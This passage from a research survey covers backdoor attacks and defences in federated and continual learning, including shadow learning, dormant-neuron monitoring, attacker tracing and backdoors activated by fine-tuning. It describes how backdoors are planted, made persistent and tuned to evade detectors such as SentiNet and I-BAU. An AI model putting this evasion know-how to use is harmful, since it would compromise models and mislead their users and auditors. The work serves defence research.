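Neurons that respond only to the trigger are hard to notice before deployment, but their activity may reveal the backdoor when someone uses it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring these neurons in the deployed model. The paper assumes that the server cannot inspect individual updates because it combines them under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers.

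The defender runs a small set of clean images through the finished model and finds neurons that remain almost inactive, which Mastour and colleagues call "dormant" neurons. The defender then uses these neurons' normal activity to calculate a separate threshold for each class. When the model classifies a new image as a speed-limit sign, for example, the defender rejects the answer if these neurons' activity exceeds the threshold for speed-limit signs.

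Mastour and colleagues tested this on a model with 90% main-task accuracy and a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. The method detected all the triggered images. How useful it would be in practice depends on how many clean images the thresholds reject. A service that handles 10 million images a day and wrongly rejects 0.1% of them will lose 10,000 clean images a day. If the trigger appears 100 times a day, only about 1% of the rejected images will be attacks.

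Another weakness is that this method needs a small set of clean examples from the main task, which raises a privacy problem, whereas BackdoorIndicator can use almost any unrelated images. If the set lacks unusual inputs, a harmless picture of a rare aeroplane might activate the quiet neurons and look like an attack. The method also leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who runs a copy without the monitor has no protection.

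### When no honest party has a triggered input

All four approaches can work without an example of the trigger, but each needs the backdoor to have some other visible effect:

| Method | Sign of a backdoor | What might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | A returned model remembers the marker too well | A backdoor that does not reinforce the marker |
| BaFFLe | The combined model makes different errors on ordinary inputs | A backdoor that leaves those errors almost unchanged |
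| CrowdGuard | Hidden neurons in a returned model behave differently on ordinary inputs | A backdoor confined to neurons that ordinary inputs do not activate |
| Quiet-neuron monitoring | Normally inactive neurons respond to an input in use | A trigger that works through neurons that are already active on clean inputs |

Monitoring has an advantage here because it checks the triggered input when it arrives, while the first three methods may never have one to check. But some triggers need no special neurons. The patterns that the IBA attack finds can work even on a model without a backdoor, so they might act mainly through neurons that the model uses for ordinary images.

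Even if a few honest participants had triggered inputs, BaFFLe would benefit little. A voter with pictures of Southwest planes might see that the new model classifies them as trucks, but a single vote would fall short of the quorum of five, just as a single liar's would. If one participant in ten has such pictures and the server picks ten voters from a large population, at least five of the voters will have them in only about one round in 600.

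## Training that never stops: shadow learning and late tracing

A filter that misses one malicious update in ten may be good enough for a model that trains for 200 rounds but far too weak for one that trains for years, because the missed updates slowly build up a backdoor. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2023) named this backdoor leakage and proposed a remedy, shadow learning, in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*. With shadow learning, the main model may well acquire the backdoor, but a second, cleaner model replaces the answers that the backdoor could have caused.

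### How a small leak adds up

Suppose that 100 participants take part in each round, 3% of them are malicious, and a filter removes 90% of the malicious updates. On average only 0.3 malicious updates get through per round, but over 12,000 rounds the total is

$$100 \times 0.03 \times (1-0.9) \times 12{,}000 = 3{,}600$$

A filter that removed 99% would let through 360 in the same time and 3,600 over 120,000 rounds, so better detection only delays the problem.

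Honest updates often erase a backdoor planted in a single attack, but here new poisoned updates with the same trigger and label keep renewing it. A low share of attackers therefore probably delays the backdoor more than it weakens it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 50 participants in each round, 3% of them malicious, for 12,000 rounds. The trigger was a black 5 × 5 pixel square in the bottom right corner, and each malicious participant had ten images containing it. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attackers wanted the model to read triggered 7s as 1s. On CIFAR-10, they wanted it to classify triggered horses as cars.

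The defences included norm clipping, added noise, the geometric median, Multi-Krum and FLAME. There were also three that have not come up so far:

- FoolsGold gives participants less influence if their contributions resemble one another.
- CRFL clips updates and adds noise during training, then combines the answers of 500 noisy copies of the model.
- SPECTRE looks for statistical outliers, in a way explained below.

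All the rival defences eventually failed, with attack success approaching 100% on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, about 85% on CIFAR-100 and about 70% on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. With shadow learning, it stayed between 0.1% and 3.0% on the four data sets. Each rival defence ran with fixed settings, so different ones, such as a tighter clipping bound, might have resisted the attack for longer. Attack success rose most slowly against SPECTRE, which Wang and colleagues made part of shadow learning.

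### Stopping before the model learns the backdoor

If a backdoor builds up slowly, the server could stop training before the model learns it. With 3% attackers on EMNIST, main-task accuracy reached 99% while attack success was still no more than 1%, so a model stopped at that point would have been nearly clean. But with 25% attackers, the model learned the backdoor before the main task, so stopping early could not have produced a model that was both accurate and nearly clean.

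A filter can make the second situation resemble the first. If 25 of 100 participants are malicious and the filter removes 90% of them without rejecting anyone honest, an average of 2.5 attackers remain among 77.5 participants, or about 3%. An imperfect filter is enough because the model stops training before the remaining attackers have much effect.

But training is continuous because the data keeps changing, and a model that has stopped training cannot adapt. Shadow learning therefore uses two models. The backbone model trains on every participant's updates in every round, so it keeps up with the data but probably acquires the backdoor. The shadow model trains only on updates from participants who pass the filter, and it stops early.

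### Which model answers

In the simplest version, the server knows the attacker's target label. Each input first goes to the backbone. If the backbone predicts any label other than the target, that prediction is final. If it predicts the target label, the input goes to the shadow model, whose prediction is used instead.

This works because the backdoor pushes inputs towards only one label. In the road-sign model, a sticker on a stop sign makes the backbone label it "speed limit". The sign then also goes to the shadow model, which, if clean, answers "stop". When the backbone labels a sign "warning", the backdoor cannot have caused that label, so the shadow model is not used. In a task with ten equally common classes, only about a tenth of ordinary inputs would reach the shadow model, so the system can tolerate a shadow model that is somewhat out of date on the other nine classes.

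The server builds the shadow model as follows:

1. It waits until the backbone's accuracy on the target label has levelled off, changing by less than 0.05% from one round to the next.
2. It asks each participant for the average representation of its images with the target label. A representation is the list of activations that an image produces in a late hidden layer.
3. It uses these averages to set up the filter, and applies the filter in the following rounds.
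4. It trains the shadow model, starting from random weights, on the participants who pass.
5. It stops when the shadow model's accuracy on the target label levels off.

In the last step, the server averages the accuracy figures that participants report, leaving out the lowest ones. If it expects up to 15% of participants to be attackers, it averages only the highest 85% of the figures. A clean shadow model should do badly on an attacker's triggered images, so including the attackers' figures would lower the average and could delay the stop.

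If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than 2% in one round, the server treats this as a change in the data, discards the shadow model and builds a new one.

A server that doesn't know the target label can start one shadow model for every label that might be the target. After 50 rounds, it keeps only the labels for which the suspected attackers stood out most clearly from the other clients. On EMNIST with 30% attackers, the right label was always among those kept if the server could rule out at least one of the ten labels beforehand. When it couldn't rule out any, it sometimes dropped the right label, and attack success rose.

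### How the filter works

SPECTRE looks for participants whose average representation is unusual. A triggered 7 labelled "1" is not much like a real 1, so including such images should shift a participant's average. But honest participants' averages may vary widely for harmless reasons, such as slanted handwriting, and this variation can hide the shift.

SPECTRE deals with this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that honest averages vary equally in all directions. Suppose honest averages typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, and an attacker's average is off by 1 unit in the second direction. Before whitening, the attacker's deviation is only a tenth of the ordinary variation in the first direction. Whitening divides each direction by its own variation, which puts the attacker 10 units from the centre, while honest participants are typically about 1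 unit away.

The server has to estimate the honest variation without knowing who is honest. If it calculated the variation across all participants, the poisoned averages would inflate it in the direction that sets them apart from honest ones. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which limits the effect of outliers. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which leaving out the whitening, or doing it with an ordinary estimate, makes the filter useless.

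The threshold is set so that the filter discards one and a half times as many participants as the server expects attackers. With 50 participants and 15% attackers, it discards about 11 to remove seven or eight. With 45% attackers, it discards about 34, including at least 11 of the 27 or 28 honest participants. This would be a serious loss with an ordinary filter, but here the honest participants still contribute to the backbone, so someone with pictures of an unusual plane can teach the model about it even after failing the filter. The filter mainly harms honest participants whose unusual images belong to the target class, because the shadow model makes the final decision in that case.

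### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter can greatly reduce the share of attackers under certain conditions. They assume that clean representations with the target label are independent draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and poisoned ones from another with mean $\mu_p$. The distance between the two, measured in units of the honest variation, is

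$$\rho = \lVert \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(\mu_p - \mu_c)\rVert$$

Let $\alpha$ be the share of participants who are malicious, and let $\xi$, which must be below 1, limit how much the poisoned representations vary compared with the clean ones. Then for any positive whole number $m$, there are constants $c_m$ and $c'_m$ such that

$$\rho \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)+\xi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{malicious share after filtering} \le c'_m\,\alpha^m$$

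with probability 90%. The result also requires $\alpha$ to be small enough and the number of participants to be large enough. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 3, then $\alpha^m$ is 0.001, so apart from the constant the filter would reduce the attackers from one in ten to one in a thousand. The constant $c_m$ depends on $m$, and a larger reduction takes a wider separation.

A second result covers the early stopping. For a simple network with two layers, and clean data in well-separated clusters, a model that stops at the right time gives triggered inputs their correct label as long as the malicious share is at most

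$$\frac{1}{4(L-1)}$$

where $L$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 1/36, or about 2.8%, so the filter would have to bring the attackers below that level.

These proofs explain why the design might work, but they do not guarantee that the system Wang and colleagues tested works. Heterogeneous participants are unlikely to form a single Gaussian, and an attacker can choose images whose representations lie close to the clean ones. The proofs also require the number of participants in a round to grow roughly in proportion to $d^2/\alpha^3$, where $d$ is the length of a representation. With only 32 numbers per representation and 15% attackers, this expression is about 300,000, while the experiments had 50 participants per round.

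### Results with 15% and 45% attackers

The main comparison used attacker shares much higher than 3%, over 1,200 rounds. The data did not change during training, and every participant had a similar mix of it. The table gives attack success rates, including the lowest that any rival defence achieved in each case.

| Data | Shadow learning, 15% attackers | Best rival, 15% | Shadow learning, 45% attackers | Best rival, 45% |
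|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.67% | 98.73% | 5.02% | 98.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.40% | 75.75% | 18.65% | 88.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.65% | 79.78% | 22.47% | 82.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.20% | 55.19% | 15.19% | 62.79% |

Main-task accuracy on EMNIST stayed above 99.5%. The photographs are harder to learn, so the shadow model must train longer, which gives the remaining attackers more time.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the shadow model stopped early and the other methods trained to the end. When Wang and colleagues also stopped SPECTRE early on EMNIST, without a backbone, it did quite well, though worse than the full method. The backbone matters more once the data change. In one test, the number of images each participant had of each digit from 2 to 5 dropped from ten to one after 400 rounds. The full method kept 99.72% main-task accuracy and 1.03% attack success with 15% attackers.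 The shadow model on its own did poorly because it had trained on too few images of those digits, and retraining a single filtered model every 400 rounds did even worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt. Some trained their models to make triggered images look like clean ones in the hidden layers, which raised attack success to at most 7.0% on EMNIST. Others knew which 30 of every 150 rounds the server used for outlier detection, and concentrated their participation in those rounds to corrupt the filter. Across all rounds, their share of participants was fixed at an average of 30%. Attack success stayed below 5% while they made up less than 40% of participants in the detection rounds. It rose as they concentrated further, then fell once too few were left in the other 120 rounds to exploit the damaged filter. If they took every place in the detection rounds, they could fill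 only 12.5% of the places in the others.

### When honest examples become scarce

A less elaborate attack did much better. In another test, 15% of participants were malicious and always kept ten triggered images labelled "1". Honest participants at first had ten real 1s each, then five, then only one. The share of attackers among the participants never changed, but their share of the images labelled "1" rose from 15% to 26% and finally to

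$$\frac{15 \times 10}{15 \times 10 + 85 \times 1} \approx 64\%$$

Attack success rose to 14.7% when each participant had five real 1s and to 74.6% when each had one. The server detected both changes in the data and built a new shadow model each time, as intended, but the data it used contained a higher concentration of poison.

Stopping the shadow model sooner reduced attack success to 4.2% and 33.8%, and lowered main-task accuracy by about one percentage point. A server would have to know it needed this stricter setting, though. Wang and colleagues say that in practice, attackers' data rarely stay fixed while everyone else's change. But an attacker has no reason to follow the trend in honest clients' data, and might choose a target label that is becoming rare.

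### What the server has to be told

Shadow learning depends heavily on what participants report about their data. Wang and colleagues compared three versions on EMNIST with the digits divided by writer, which makes the data heterogeneous:

| What each participant sends for filtering | Attack success, 15% attackers | Attack success, 45% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of every image with the target label | 1.07% | 5.34% |
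| One average over its images with the target label | 3.07% | 11.06% |
| One average over all its images | 57.19% | 73.59% |

The last version is the most private, but it largely fails. Someone who writes many 7s and few 1s may differ from other people far more than ten poisoned images would shift an average. This version kept attack success between 2.2% and 13.4% when every participant had a similar mix of digits, but attack success reached 98.3% when the data were artificially divided so that each participant had only four of the ten digits.

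More detailed reports reveal more about the participants. Even an average does little to protect a participant who has only one image of the target class, because the average is then that image's representation. Adding random noise to the reports and updates may help. With moderate noise, main-task accuracy on EMNIST remained at least 99.3% and attack success was at most 4.2%, but this test used the evenly mixed data.

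The server also needs individual updates and averages, so it cannot use ordinary secure aggregation. Wang and colleagues suggest that special cryptographic tools could make the defence compatible with secure aggregation.

They also assume that attackers may choose any training data but otherwise follow the protocol, computing their updates and reports correctly. This excludes model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the update. It also excludes a much simpler attack, in which the attacker trains on triggered images but reports the average of clean ones, and so would pass the filter as an ordinary participant. Running the participants' software on trusted hardware could enforce the assumption, but without such hardware, attackers seem to have little reason to comply.

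The server also has to guess the highest plausible share of attackers, which determines how many participants it discards. In the experiments, this guess was always exactly right.

### Attackers who leave, and backdoors that stay

All the results so far in this section come from attackers who keep sending poison. They say little about what happens to a backdoor once its makers have gone. Lian and colleagues define persistence as the attack success rate measured $t$ rounds after the last malicious update:

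$$\text{ASR-}t = \text{ASR}(w_{T_{\text{last}}+t})$$

$T_{\text{last}}$ is the last round in which the server includes a malicious update in the shared model. Main-task accuracy and attack success have to come from the same round, because a repair that ruins the model would also lower attack success. Lian and colleagues call success during an ongoing attack exposure rather than persistence, because new malicious updates keep reinforcing the backdoor.

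Some backdoors survive many rounds of honest training. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) proposes an attack in which the trigger has four parts and 14 participants each train on a different combination. Lian and colleagues list its success rates after 120 honest rounds as 99.5% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German road signs. Another attack had a success rate of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds, although that was the best of three runs.

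These numbers are hard to compare. A success rate of 57.8% is a much smaller drop if the attack started from 60% than if it started from 100%, and 14 attackers can send more poison than the usual four. The number of rounds also differs, since 120 is only 1% of the 12,000 in the leakage experiment. Much of the information is missing too, as 12 of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues examined report no period of purely honest training.

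It may still be long enough for an attacker. If an attacking group returned for one round in every 120, the server would have nothing malicious to detect in more than 99% of rounds.

Shadow learning should work well against attackers who have left. A new shadow model starts from random weights and learns only from current participants, so it doesn't inherit an old backdoor from the backbone. But attackers who are active while the shadow model trains may get a backdoor into it. The shadow model then stops learning, so honest training can't weaken the backdoor, which stays until the data change enough for the server to build a new shadow model.

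### An attack that switches on and off

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues tested such a stop-and-go attack in *Never Too Late* (2022). Starting in round 40, three of the 100 participants sent poisoned updates in five rounds, and behaved honestly for three rounds between one attack and the next. On MNIST, attack success reached about 94% with no visible loss of main-task accuracy.

Attacking in consecutive rounds planted the backdoor fastest but caused a sudden drop in accuracy that a server might notice. When the attackers took long breaks, honest training weakened the backdoor and they needed more rounds. Attacks early in training failed.

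FedCav did not detect the attack. In this method, participants report how badly the shared model does on their own data, and the server raises an alarm if at least half report a sharp deterioration. Zeng and colleagues also compared each returned model with the shared one. With heterogeneous data, the average cosine similarity was 0.746 for honest participants and 0.727 for attackers. A statistical test found no significant difference, so they call the two groups indistinguishable. But five rounds with three attackers yield only 15 malicious models, and a test on so few could easily miss a real difference.

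The schedule also helped the attackers, because all three took part in every attack round. A server that picks ten of 100 participants at random would pick all three in only about one round in 1,350.

### Tracing a discovered backdoor

If nobody notices the attack during training, a server may still identify the attackers later. Zeng and colleagues start from one triggered input that someone caught after the model went into use. Their method works without knowing which part of the input is the trigger, but it requires the shared model from every round, every participant's update, and a record of who sent each update.

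The first step is to find the rounds in which somebody attacked. The server runs the captured input through all the stored models and compares each output with that of the final model. Suppose the final model reads a triggered 7 as a "3" with 98% confidence. The stored models from six consecutive rounds might give these values:

| Round | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
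| Confidence in "3" | 1% | 62% | 55% | 51% | 49% | 83% |

Every model from round 40 onwards has the backdoor, because each one builds on the last. A high value therefore doesn't prove that an attack happened in that round, but the jumps at rounds 40 and 44 are suspicious. The real method uses the whole output and measures similarity in three ways. Three outlier detectors then flag sudden changes by majority vote.

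The second step is to count how often each participant took part in the suspicious rounds. Zeng and colleagues reason that an attacker has about a 50% chance of appearing in an attack round, and an honest participant at most a 10% chance. An attacker is therefore 25 times as likely to appear in two such rounds. But with three attackers and 97 honest participants, there are 32 times as many honest participants, so someone who appears twice is still slightly more likely to be honest. If each of five attack rounds included seven honest participants, about four of the 97 would appear at least twice by chance, but only 0.3 on average would appear three times or more. Zeng and colleagues flag only participants who appear more than twice.

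The results on handwritten digits, when all attackers used the whole trigger, were as follows:

| What the server looked for | Share of those flagged that were guilty | Share of the guilty that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rounds, when there were 5 | 84.5% | 60.7% |
| Attack rounds, when there were 12 | 86.5% | 48.3% |
| Attackers, when there were 3 | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Attackers, when there were 10 | 52.7% | 48.0% |

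The method missed more rounds in longer attacks because the later rounds hardly changed a backdoor that was already in place. With three attackers, almost a third of the participants it flagged were honest. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to investigate, but not for automatic bans. When Zeng and colleagues used Krum for comparison, only 22% of the participants it flagged were guilty.

Attackers can avoid suspicion by taking part only once each. Five attack rounds with three attackers each would then require 15 attackers instead of three, and the resulting backdoor was weaker and easier to forget. So the threat of tracing makes an attack harder, unless the attacker can easily create new identities. The method also depends on a small population of participants. If each participant is a phone that takes part in only one round in a thousand, an attacker will seldom appear in three attack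 rounds.

### What the server must keep

The records take up a lot of space. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of an image model with 2.7 million parameters takes about 11 megabytes. Storing ten updates and the shared model in each of 12,000 rounds would take about 1.4 terabytes, which is manageable. For a keyboard model with 10 million parameters and 10,000 users per round, each round's updates would take 400 gigabytes.

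Privacy is probably the greater obstacle. An update can reveal which words its sender typed, and secure aggregation is meant to prevent anyone from building an archive of updates labelled by sender. Zeng and colleagues argue that a server should keep such records anyway, for audits and for sharing out profits. Keeping them is more plausible when the participants are a few companies under contract than when they are people's phones.

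Somebody also has to recognise the triggered input. Zeng and colleagues consider this easy because a triggered input consistently gets the attacker's label. But one misread digit looks like any other mistake, so only someone who sees several failures or has reason to suspect an attack can notice the pattern.

### Subtracting what the attackers added

Once it has a list of suspects, the server can try to remove their contributions. The final model is the initial one plus the average update from each round, so the server can calculate how much each suspect added and subtract it:

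$$\hat w = \rho\left(w_T - \sum_{t\in T_a}\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k\in A_t}\Delta w_k^t\right)$$

Here $w_T$ is the final model, $T_a$ is the set of attack rounds, $S_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$, $A_t$ is the set of attackers among them, and $\Delta w_k^t$ is the update from participant $k$. The factor $\rho$ rescales the result to make up for the missing updates. If an attacker in a round with ten participants sent an update of +2.0 for some parameter, that update added 0.2 to the parameter in the shared model. If the parameter is now 1.5, subtracting the 0.2 gives 1.3 before rescaling.

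| Data and trigger | Main-task accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, whole trigger | 98.51% → 96.90% | 97.57% → 5.57% |
| Digits, split trigger | 98.92% → 95.46% | 98.42% → 17.98% |
| Clothing, whole trigger | 87.49% → 82.17% | 99.50% → 8.03% |
| Clothing, split trigger | 85.30% → 79.85% | 99.80% → 18.89% |

The repair removed most of each backdoor. It worked less well when the attackers had split the trigger, since the server then has to find the contributors of every piece. The repaired models were 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models nobody had attacked. On digits, the error rate was 3.1% or 4.5% after repair, compared with 0.33% for an unattacked model. Zeng and colleagues ran these tests only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small, simple images.

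The model may lose accuracy partly because subtraction doesn't completely undo an attack. After round 40, honest participants trained a model that already contained the backdoor, so their updates differed from those they would have sent without the attack. Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the repaired model and a "healthy" one, but they define the healthy model as the sum of the same honest updates, so their proof doesn't cover this indirect influence. The proof also leaves out the effect of $\rho$ on rounds without attackers.

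A server with these records could instead return to the model it stored just before the first attack round and continue training without the suspected clients. It would lose what honest clients had contributed since then. Zeng and colleagues also object that retraining is expensive and that the new model might be attacked as well. But if the server had identified the first attack round correctly, the restored model would contain no trace of the backdoor, even if the server had missed later attack rounds.

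## Continual learning: triggers that outlast or await later training

Many backdoors disappear undetected because a model that keeps learning new tasks tends to forget the planted behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested three well-known attacks on a sequence of five image tasks and found that they failed after the model had learned two or three new tasks. However, the team also designed backdoors that survived the whole sequence. Other researchers have built backdoors that have no effect, even when the trigger is present, until the model's new owner trains or adapts it. A scan on the day of delivery may therefore miss them.

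### How ordinary backdoors fade

Guo and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and planted the backdoors during the first task. One attack used a fixed patch, as in the road-sign example. Another used a trigger that varied from image to image, and the third poisoned images without changing their labels. They trained the model with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which limits forgetting by using the model's earlier outputs as extra training targets.

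They tracked the backdoors using heat maps that show which parts of an image most affected the model's answer. For a picture of a dog with the trigger in the bottom right corner, the map at first highlighted the corner, and the model answered "cat". After a few more tasks, the map highlighted the dog's face, and the model answered "dog" again. In a similar test with a replay method, the attack with unchanged labels failed at the second task, the fixed patch at the third, and the changing trigger at the fourth.

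A heat map shows only one picture, and the average attack success rates suggest a more gradual decline. With LwF, the three attacks succeeded 73–75% of the time on average over the five tasks. Success rates of 100%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, for example, would average 75%.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, also weakens some backdoors much faster than others. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a user who downloads a backdoored model for German traffic signs and fine-tunes it on Belgian ones. A backdoor the attacker had written into the weights by hand vanished after one pass through the new data. One planted with poisoned images, as in BadNets, faded slowly, and one built into the network's structure remained.

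The new data also affect how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a BadNets backdoor on several photo datasets. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 4.5% on Caltech101, but only from 97.9% to 63.6% on SUN397.

### Why some neurons barely change

To find out what a lasting backdoor would need, Guo and colleagues measured how much networks change between tasks. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, two at a time, with six methods against forgetting. For each layer $i$ they calculated

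$$L_i = \Big\lVert \sum_j \Delta_i^j \Big\rVert$$

where $\Delta_i^j$ is the change in neuron $j$ from one task to the next. They then combined the layers into one figure for each method. It was 3.93 for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the spring-like penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, and 9.52 for A-GEM, which stores examples of old tasks and replays them. These figures are only good for comparing methods. The formula adds up the changes before taking their size, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

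The differences within a single network matter more to an attacker. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained a larger network on the five CIFAR-10 tasks with A-GEM. After the first task, they picked out 200 neurons that were important to it and 200 others at random. During the later tasks, the important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones' by 0.36. (The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same comparison, which would make the difference threefold instead of sevenfold.)

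A-GEM does not penalise changes to important parameters, so such a penalty cannot explain why a backdoor survives later training with it. Guo and colleagues found that the tasks mostly relied on different neurons. The overlap between any two tasks, measured as the number of neurons both use divided by the number that at least one uses, was at most 6.4%. Training on new tasks therefore mostly leaves the first task's neurons unchanged, so a backdoor that depends on them should last.

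### Backdoors tied to stable neurons

Guo and colleagues' attack ties the trigger to neurons of this kind. They considered two attackers. One hides altered code in the training software, which affects every task, but never sees the data. The other controls the training of a single task, while all the other tasks are trained honestly. To check that the choice of neurons mattered, they also tried tying the trigger to randomly chosen neurons, and over 20 runs that backdoor began to fail at the second task.

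The table shows the single-task attack on the five CIFAR-10 tasks:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Penalises changes to important parameters | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| EWC | Does the same with another measure of importance | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| XdG | Switches on different neurons for each task | 86% | 78% | 82% |
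| LwF | Uses the model's earlier answers as targets | 88% | 83% | 90% |
| DGR | Replays generated examples | 64% | 63% | 89% |
| A-GEM | Replays stored examples | 91% | 88% | 93% |

The altered code did slightly better with most methods, succeeding 89–95% of the time. The single-task attack lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points. A defender might notice a loss of 8 points, but only with a clean model to compare against.

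These success rates appear to be averages over the tasks, which makes a late decline hard to see. Guo and colleagues give a figure for the last task in an experiment with text. A language model learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten tasks, and the backdoor made it file a post about ice hockey under baseball if the post ended with the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford. Attack success averaged 93.4% and was lowest in the final task, at 85%. In tests on images, attack success fell by less than 2 percentage points per task on average. The backdoors therefore fade slowly enough to last through five or ten tasks, but a model that learns hundreds of tasks might still lose them.

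A model that has forgotten its ordinary tasks may still keep the backdoor. On a harder sequence of ten digit tasks, one network trained with DGR was only 26% accurate, yet the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

### SentiNet and I-BAU

Guo and colleagues tested the single-task backdoor against a detector and a repair method. The detector, SentiNet, examines images while the model is in use. It finds the region that most affected the model's answer and copies that region onto other images. If the model then gives them all the same label, the region is probably a trigger. The repair method, I-BAU, searches for small input changes that cause errors and trains the model to resist them.

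| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 90% |
| SentiNet | 81% | 89.5% |
| I-BAU | 79% | 88% |

Both defences had almost no effect, but the attacker had prepared for each. To evade SentiNet, Guo and colleagues trained the model so that the important region in a triggered image resembled the one in a clean image. To withstand I-BAU, they trained the model to resist the kind of input change that the repair looks for, which left the repair little to correct.

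This is a fair test of an adaptive attacker, but the plain version of the backdoor might not have evaded SentiNet. In Guo and colleagues' heat maps, the highlighted region stayed on the trigger through all five tasks, which is the sign SentiNet detects. With an ordinary backdoor, this sign disappears as the model forgets the backdoor. The test also covered only one network, one data set, one learning method and a fixed patch. Guo and colleagues' version with an orange ball somewhere in the scene as the trigger succeeded 86% of the time with LwF. A ball that varies in size and position may be harder to isolate than a patch in a corner.

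### Poison in another task's data

Earlier attacks on continual learning mostly aimed to make a model forget. Guo and colleagues cite several from 2020 to 2023. In two papers, the first with Dawson, Umer and Polikar studied attacks that make a model forget a chosen task or form a "false memory" of it. Other groups later poisoned the examples a model generates for replay, or tried to lower accuracy on particular tasks.

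In these attacks, data supplied for one task can damage performance on another. Suppose a model learns to read road signs in its first task, and an attacker contributes poisoned data to the third. If the model starts misreading signs, an inspector will find nothing wrong with the road-sign images. The inspector has to examine the data for every task the model has learned since it last read signs correctly.

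Retesting old tasks after each new one would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but some forgetting is normal, so the defender would have to decide how much is suspicious. Retesting would still miss errors that appear only when a trigger is present.

### One malicious supplier

*Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) studies a system that learns from many data suppliers in turn, one of whom is malicious. The system keeps a large pretrained image model fixed and learns a pool of "prompts", which are short lists of numbers. It normally feeds each image into the model together with the prompts that match it best. This lets it learn new tasks without storing old data, which is useful when suppliers do not allow long-term storage.

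The attacker supplied the images for one class, poisoned at most 25 of them and left their labels correct. The attacker did not know the model or the other suppliers' data. Nguyen and colleagues divided a data set of 200 classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and measured attack success against several learning methods:

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
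| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Longer sequences of tasks weakened the backdoor, just as they weakened the model's ordinary knowledge. CODA-Prompt resisted the backdoor best, probably because it mixes all the prompts, so the ones learned from clean data still influence the answer. In tests on bird pictures, an older attack, Narcissus, succeeded often at first, but its average success rate fell sharply over five tasks.

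Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their triggers worked on clean models, meaning ones that nobody had attacked. An early version worked in 34–97% of cases, depending on the learning method and number of tasks. Like the patterns found by IBA, the computer-generated trigger was exploiting a weakness that clean models already had. After a change to the attack, the triggers never worked on clean models. Without this check, an experiment may count a clean model's failure as a backdoor that the detector missed.

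The prompts might also help a defender. In one of the systems, triggered images consistently matched a prompt that clean images hardly matched. A monitor could flag inputs that select a rarely used prompt, much as Mastour and colleagues flag inputs that activate quiet neurons. Like their method, it would risk flagging clean but unusual images.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning completes

Fine-tuning on clean data is known as a defence because it weakens ordinary backdoors, but Li and colleagues designed an attack that depends on it. The attacker publishes a pretrained model that behaves like a clean one, and the victim's fine-tuning strengthens the planted behaviour until the trigger works. Earlier attacks of this type, from 2019 and 2022, needed data similar to the victim's. Li and colleagues instead simulated the fine-tuning on public photographs, assuming that most users train in similar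 ways.

In the hardest test, the attacker used only ImageNet, and the victim fine-tuned the model on one of five other data sets. The trigger succeeded 0.11–0.61% of the time before fine-tuning and 99.16–99.67% of the time afterwards. On one of the data sets, Li and colleagues also varied the training settings and tried five ways of fine-tuning, from adjusting a few parameters to retraining the whole network. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every case.

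Li and colleagues do not report how often the trigger works on a clean model after the same fine-tuning. The trigger is a nearly invisible change to the whole image, found by optimisation, so it could partly exploit weaknesses that clean models also have, as the early triggers in *Attack on Prompt* did. The trigger does not work before fine-tuning, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because fine-tuning changes clean models too.

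Li and colleagues tried seven detectors, all of which flagged BadNets but passed this model as clean. Li and colleagues don't say outright whether they ran the detectors before or after fine-tuning. They explain the result by saying that the detectors look for a backdoor that already works, which makes sense only if they ran them before fine-tuning. They also report no results for clean models, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

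Very little training may be enough to activate such a backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that the attacker installs and then conceals, mainly by adjusting the last layers. The earlier layers still contain traces of it. Users often fine-tune only the last layers to save computation, which disrupts the concealment. The backdoor can return even if the user updates only the running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal activity.

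### BadBone: adaptation without changing the weights

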